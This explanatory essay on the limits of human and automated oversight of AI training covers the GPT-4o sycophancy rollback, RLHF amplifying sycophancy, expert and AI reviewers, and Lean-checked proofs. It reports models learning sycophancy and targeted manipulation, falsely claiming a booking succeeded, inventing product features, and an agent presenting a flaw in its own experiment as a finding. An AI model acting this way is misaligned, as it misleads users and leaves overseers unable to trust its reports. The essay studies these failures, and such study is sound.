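In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions two days later, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

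OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

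OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change, including those involving memory and fresher data, "may have played a part". Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company did not publish a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the thumbs data, so although user feedback plausibly contributed, OpenAI's account doesn't show how much.

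The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It sided with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

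These users were not hurried contractors, and nobody had told them to reward accuracy. When they gave a flattering reply a thumbs-up, they may have been truthfully reporting that they liked it. The mistake was to treat a thumbs-up as a measure of whether the reply was good for them.

### When training amplifies an error

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such feedback makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user says that ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, and the model either agrees or corrects the user. In the simplest case, every agreeing reply gets one score from the reward model and every correction gets another. If training maximizes reward with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, then

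new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(β × (score for agreeing − score for correcting))

where β is the strength of optimization. If the model originally agrees 30% of the time and agreement scores one point higher, it will agree 54% of the time when β is 1 and 76% when β is 2. If corrections score one point higher instead, agreement falls to 14% when β is 1. A model that already knows the answer well, and agrees only 1% of the time, will still agree only 7% of the time when β is 2.

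In practice, scores vary among both agreeing replies and corrections. Under weak optimization, the model shifts toward whichever group scores higher on average. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

The formula does not depend on why raters preferred agreement, so haste, ignorance and a liking for flattery have the same effect if they produce the same difference in scores.

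The formula also explains why RLHF does not always increase sycophancy. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that optimizing a model against the Starling reward model made it only marginally more sycophantic. In one test, which measured feedback on poems that users said they liked or disliked, the reward model did not seem to encourage sycophancy. But Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoring agreement were common in their experiments, and that behavior shifted in every configuration they tried.

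A model can learn to exploit an error that few raters make, if it can identify those raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on approval from simulated users. Some users asked for support with harmful plans, such as returning to drugs, and gave the model good ratings when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to identify them from hints in their background and encouraged them, while giving the others sensible advice. An average approval score would hardly have revealed the problem, and standard sycophancy tests often showed no clear increase.

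In another of their experiments, users erred because they could not see the error message that a chatbot got when it tried to book a trip. They gave it bad ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Still, within a few rounds of training, the model learned to exploit both users' wish for validation and their lack of information.

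### Would more time have helped?

Nothing in the conversation revealed the error to users in the booking experiment, so more time would not have helped them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a similar situation and tried giving evaluators better information. Their chatbot advised customers who could not see the products' specifications. The evaluator was a language model playing the customer, so fatigue and time pressure were not factors.

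Each customer's score measured how well the purchase served them. A product that lacked a required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $400 when a $300 model would have done scored 0.75. When the evaluator rated conversations as soon as they ended, training raised customers' satisfaction, but customers' average score fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three options had it.

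Liang and colleagues then showed the evaluator a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the feature, before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and the purchase score now both rose during training, and the chatbot admitted that none of the options was 8K. People in an online study of the two chatbots also did better with the one trained this way. The method requires finding out or simulating what happens next, which is easier for a television purchase than for advice whose effects take years to appear.

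*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives further evidence that high satisfaction ratings can hide such problems. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, but in a shopping test the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

More time would probably have prevented many of the false approvals on the tasks that Wen and colleagues used. People who read a whole QuALITY story can usually answer the questions about it, and an experienced programmer could write harder tests in an afternoon than the raters wrote in ten minutes. But the debate judges whose ratings trained one of the reading models already had unlimited time. More of their judgments would not have helped the reward model while it had no access to the story.

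The programming model would have needed a reward based on more demanding tests. If raters with more time had written them, the model would have had to solve more of the problem to earn its reward, though it could still have learned to write code that failed on cases the tests did not cover. ChatGPT's users already had as much time as they wanted, but they had no reason to mark down a reply that pleased them, and they often could not know how the advice would turn out.

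## What changed when experts or proof checkers did the judging

ChatGPT's users often could not tell how the model's advice would turn out, but a doctor or a lawyer sometimes could. An obvious response to the failures of non-expert raters is to hire experts in the subject. If raters went wrong mainly because laboratories had hired the wrong people or told them too little, experts with good instructions should make few mistakes, and any they still make need another explanation.

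### Expertise that fits in a manual

By 2024, OpenAI was using contractors with years of Python experience to review code for CriticGPT. Cen and colleagues went further for their video descriptions and spent a year with more than 100 filmmakers, cinematographers, game designers and other professionals, defining the terms people should use to describe a clip.

They did this after reviewing eight widely used sets of video descriptions. Annotators often confused a zoom, in which only the lens changes, with a forward camera movement. They called any high view a "bird's-eye view", which strictly means looking straight down. Others left out the camera's movements or called a scene "inspiring".

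Most of these errors are specific to contractors. The team wrote definitions for more than 200 visual features, with rules for difficult cases, and intended them for people with or without professional training. Professionals needed the rules because they often use the same terms differently. A laboratory that hired cinematographers without giving them definitions would have collected conflicting labels.

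Definitions don't prevent every error. Both people and models mistook a hand on the right side of the screen for the subject's right hand. Anyone can work out which hand it is, but few people stop to check.

### Scientists rate the reviewers

Peer review is harder to reduce to written instructions. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). If both had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have rejected 75% of each other's choices. The reviewers' expertise therefore made some difference, but a single committee's verdict was a poor substitute for ground truth.

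Kim and colleagues separated several judgments that a verdict on a paper combines, including whether it has a particular flaw and how much the flaw matters. They recruited 45 scientists from matching subfields to rate 2,960 individual criticisms in reviews of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones and, for those that were at least marginally significant, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The work took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism.

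Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from AI agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could open each paper's supplementary files and code. One agent objected that a program for simulating molecules could fail once it had stored too many similar shapes. It quoted the relevant line of code and a warning in the software's documentation.

The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models did about as well as that reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the highest-rated human did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

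The design favored the AI reviewers in two ways. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine, so the models could leave out their weaker points. They also had to attach quotations, which helped them on the evidence criterion. But choosing the best human reviewer for each paper after the ratings were in made the comparison harder for the models.

The overlap between reviewers matters more for oversight. On average, a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the issues that the first had raised, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1% of them. Reviewers don't try to list every flaw, but a laboratory that asked one expert to check each answer would probably miss much of what another would mention. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms concerned issues that no human reviewer had raised. Adding more AI reviewers would help less, because they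 tend to repeat each other. On a separate measure, overlap was 21% between AI reviewers and 3% between human ones.

The AI reviewers often misunderstood methods customary in a subfield, lost track of material spread over many files, and exaggerated minor problems. A rater from outside the subfield would have struggled to recognize a criticism based on such a misunderstanding. Subject knowledge therefore affected the ratings, though the human reviewers who had it still overlooked many issues.

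### Planted errors in teaching scores

Experts can also overlook an error that an AI system shows them. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this in *EduPanel* with 12 people from universities in Taiwan who had teaching experience. The participants watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw scores and explanations from an AI judge, recorded how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores.

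Dong and colleagues replaced some of the AI's scores with scores that differed by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors. After the team removed unclear cases, 26 errors remained, which gave 312 opportunities to catch one.

| AI score shown to the experts | Share they disagreed with |
|---|---|
| About right | 10% |
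| Wrong by two points | 29% |
| Wrong by three points | 41% |
| Wrong by four points | 55% |
| All planted errors | 44% |

With rates like these, most objections would be false alarms if errors were rare. If 50 of 1,000 AI scores were wrong, the experts would object to 22 of those and to 95 of the 950 right ones, so fewer than one in five objections would be justified.

The team kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video, so lack of subject knowledge does not explain the missed ones. The scoring standards may explain some of them. Before the experts saw any AI scores, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.38. One researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, so the experts may sometimes have had good reason to disagree with them.

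However, the false scores rarely misled the experts. They changed their own score in 21% of the cases with a planted error, and only 17% of those changes moved toward the false score. That is about 11 of the 312 cases. The experts had already scored each video, so they could reject the AI's opinion by leaving their own score alone. This supports Tufano and colleagues' suggestion that people should finish their own review before they see an automated one.

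The AI judge also flagged an error that all 12 experts missed. A biology video placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but it happens before meiosis begins. One expert said they didn't know enough to judge the point. The experts knew about teaching, and a biology teacher might well have caught the mistake. Whether someone counts as an expert depends on the error, just as who counted as a non-expert in the sandwiching experiments depended on the model and the task.

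### Work that looks finished

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) compared people with different levels of expertise on a single task. Twenty designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists had 30 minutes to use the same AI coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute and think about what it could show.

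When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it made a circular argument. Suppose it labels employees as likely to leave if they attend few meetings, then trains a model to predict that label from the number of meetings. The model will be highly accurate, but its accuracy won't measure how well it predicts who leaves. Of the 20 participants, 15 submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw.

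The more expert participants divided the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions more often. They understood the work better but finished less of it. Participants who left more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid result. A rater who judged submissions by how complete they looked would probably have preferred some of the worst ones.

Ma and colleagues had only 20 participants, so they treat these patterns as hypotheses. Time pressure may also explain some of the errors, because the company that first used the task to assess job applicants gave them several days to complete it.

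Staff at the research group Epoch AI graded newer models' work by hand to look for such flaws. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. Each model was given roughly the information a new employee would get and made one attempt per task, without human help.

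Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their text length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader of the final report who did not check the settings could easily have believed it.

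Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees. The two models in the title are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. But when graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

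One reason for the difference is that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade. But hand grading has its own weaknesses, because luck can affect a model's average when there are so few tasks, and the grades reflect only one organization's standard. Hand grading can also show that a model is good enough at a task. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step.

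### Replacing the rater

Experts are scarce and slow, so developers often try to avoid having a human rate each output. They can run tests, give the judge a rubric (a written list of requirements), ask another model for feedback, or, in some areas, require a formal proof that a computer checks line by line. People still have to judge something with each of these methods.

| Substitute | What it can settle | What people still have to judge |
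|---|---|---|
| Tests | Whether a program gives the right output for chosen inputs | Whether those inputs cover the cases that matter |
| Written rubric | Whether an output meets each listed requirement, if the judge can tell | Whether the list is complete and gives each item the right weight |
| AI feedback | Which output another model prefers | Whether that model knows enough and has no consistent bias |
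| Formal proof | Whether a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the statement and assumptions are the intended ones |

Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed the danger of weak tests, but writing more demanding ones requires someone to think of the difficult cases.

The AI judge in the teaching study combined a rubric with AI feedback. One part listed possible errors in the video, another scored factual accuracy and coverage, and a third simulated the intended student. Its average error against the experts' consensus was 0.85 points, about the same as a typical expert's 0.87.

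The judge's accuracy depended on the information it had. When Dong and colleagues gave it only the transcript, its average error against the reference scores rose from 0.55 to 1.07 points. Wen and colleagues' reward models were similarly limited, because they scored arguments about stories they could not read.

AI judges also have biases that repeated scoring will not remove. EduPanel scored each video three times and averaged the results, but the version based on Google's Gemini still scored visual qualities 0.67 points too high. A version based on a GPT model had almost no average bias on those qualities. Hong found that the models in Epoch's test preferred their own work to better work by people. If a laboratory trained a model on such a judge's feedback, the model could learn the judge's habits.

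A model that plays a person may exaggerate how that person would react. When Dong and colleagues changed the intended audience from middle-school pupils to first-year university students, EduPanel raised its scores for suitable vocabulary by an average of 1.43 points, while human raters raised theirs by 0.57. Experiments that use simulated users in place of non-experts could have the same problem.

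Kim and colleagues used their scientists' ratings to build an automatic benchmark, so that future AI reviewers can be tested without paying the scientists again. The best model they tested scored 50.5%. The benchmark will be useful only while its judgments of newer models' criticisms match the ones scientists would make, and checking that will require more ratings from scientists.

### A theorem checked in Lean

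Formal proof replaces more of a rater's work than any other substitute does. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the computer accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. A reader who trusts the software does not need to follow the argument, however long it is.

In 2026, OpenAI used AI to prove that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use theories of this type to describe the forces between elementary particles, but had no rigorous construction of one. A committee of five theoretical and mathematical physicists reviewed the result. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that the hard question was whether the proof established the theorem OpenAI had announced, rather than whether it was valid, "which a computer settles".

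Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, and writes the formal statement "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, so the proof checker Lean will accept the proof. Checking each line again will not reveal the problem. Someone has to notice that the statement should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

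Something similar happened with Yang–Mills theory, although the gap was much smaller. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction was based on, and Lean does not check attribution.

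The physicists were therefore still essential, but they now had to compare a formal statement with an idea they already understood, rather than verify a long argument step by step. That is easier for an expert but probably still impossible for a non-expert, who would not know what a theory must satisfy to count as Yang–Mills theory.

AI-written Lean code requires other checks too. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends that readers test such code before relying on it, and reports that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's release. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that proof checkers are good at catching.

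Experts still have to read proofs written in ordinary prose. For the First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 referees had a week to grade five AI systems' solutions to ten unpublished research problems. They did not know which system had written each solution, and they gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work.

Most tasks in RLHF have no formal statement to check. For example, nobody has defined a good book summary in terms a computer could apply. Even for the ibuprofen question, a proof checker could confirm that a warning follows from the premise that the drug raises blood pressure, but it could not confirm the premise, which requires medical evidence and someone who can evaluate it.

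### Who is an unaided non-expert now?

Experiments on oversight compare people who have help with people who do not, which is harder now that anyone working online can consult a chatbot. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured how often workers do this on Prolific, the website where Recchia and colleagues had recruited participants for one of their sandwiching experiments.

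When asked directly, 11% of workers admitted ever using AI to help with a study. An indirect method that concealed individual answers gave an estimate of 14%. Sehgal and colleagues then matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific. Of these users, 68% had used ChatGPT for at least one study, but the group used it on only 1% of its 712,930 submissions.

Most workers' answers therefore appear to be their own. The true rate of chatbot use could be higher because most of these workers also used other chatbots, which the researchers could not see. It could be lower across Prolific as a whole, since many workers don't use ChatGPT every week.

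The top 5% of workers produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. A random sample of ten people from these 408 would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of those heavy users. That person might not use AI on the task in question, but one undisclosed user could noticeably change the average of a group of ten.

The 1% figure may also be too low for research on oversight. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid studies, and oversight experiments often ask people to spend many minutes on difficult questions for a bonus. About half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, and in about half, workers used AI for a choice, rating or exact answer, the formats that raters typically use. Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended responses.

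Researchers rarely notice AI use, or at least rarely object to it. They paid for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions explicitly prohibited AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay. If raters also use AI when they compare a model's answers, a laboratory may pay for human feedback and receive AI feedback without knowing which model supplied it.

Undisclosed help can distort a sandwiching experiment in either direction. If people in the unaided group consult a good model, the official assistant will seem to help less than it does. If only one person does so, the researchers may mistake that person for an unusually capable non-expert. Bowman and colleagues could not completely rule this out for their two high scorers.

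One response is to accept that people have chatbots and compare a new oversight method with a non-expert using an ordinary chatbot. This would show whether the method improves on what people can already do, but not what they can judge without any AI. To measure unaided judgment, researchers may have to watch participants work. Ma and colleagues had a researcher present in person throughout each session, which took about two hours. After participants had built their models with the agent, they spent another 30 minutes improving a flawed plan and evaluating a notebook without AI.
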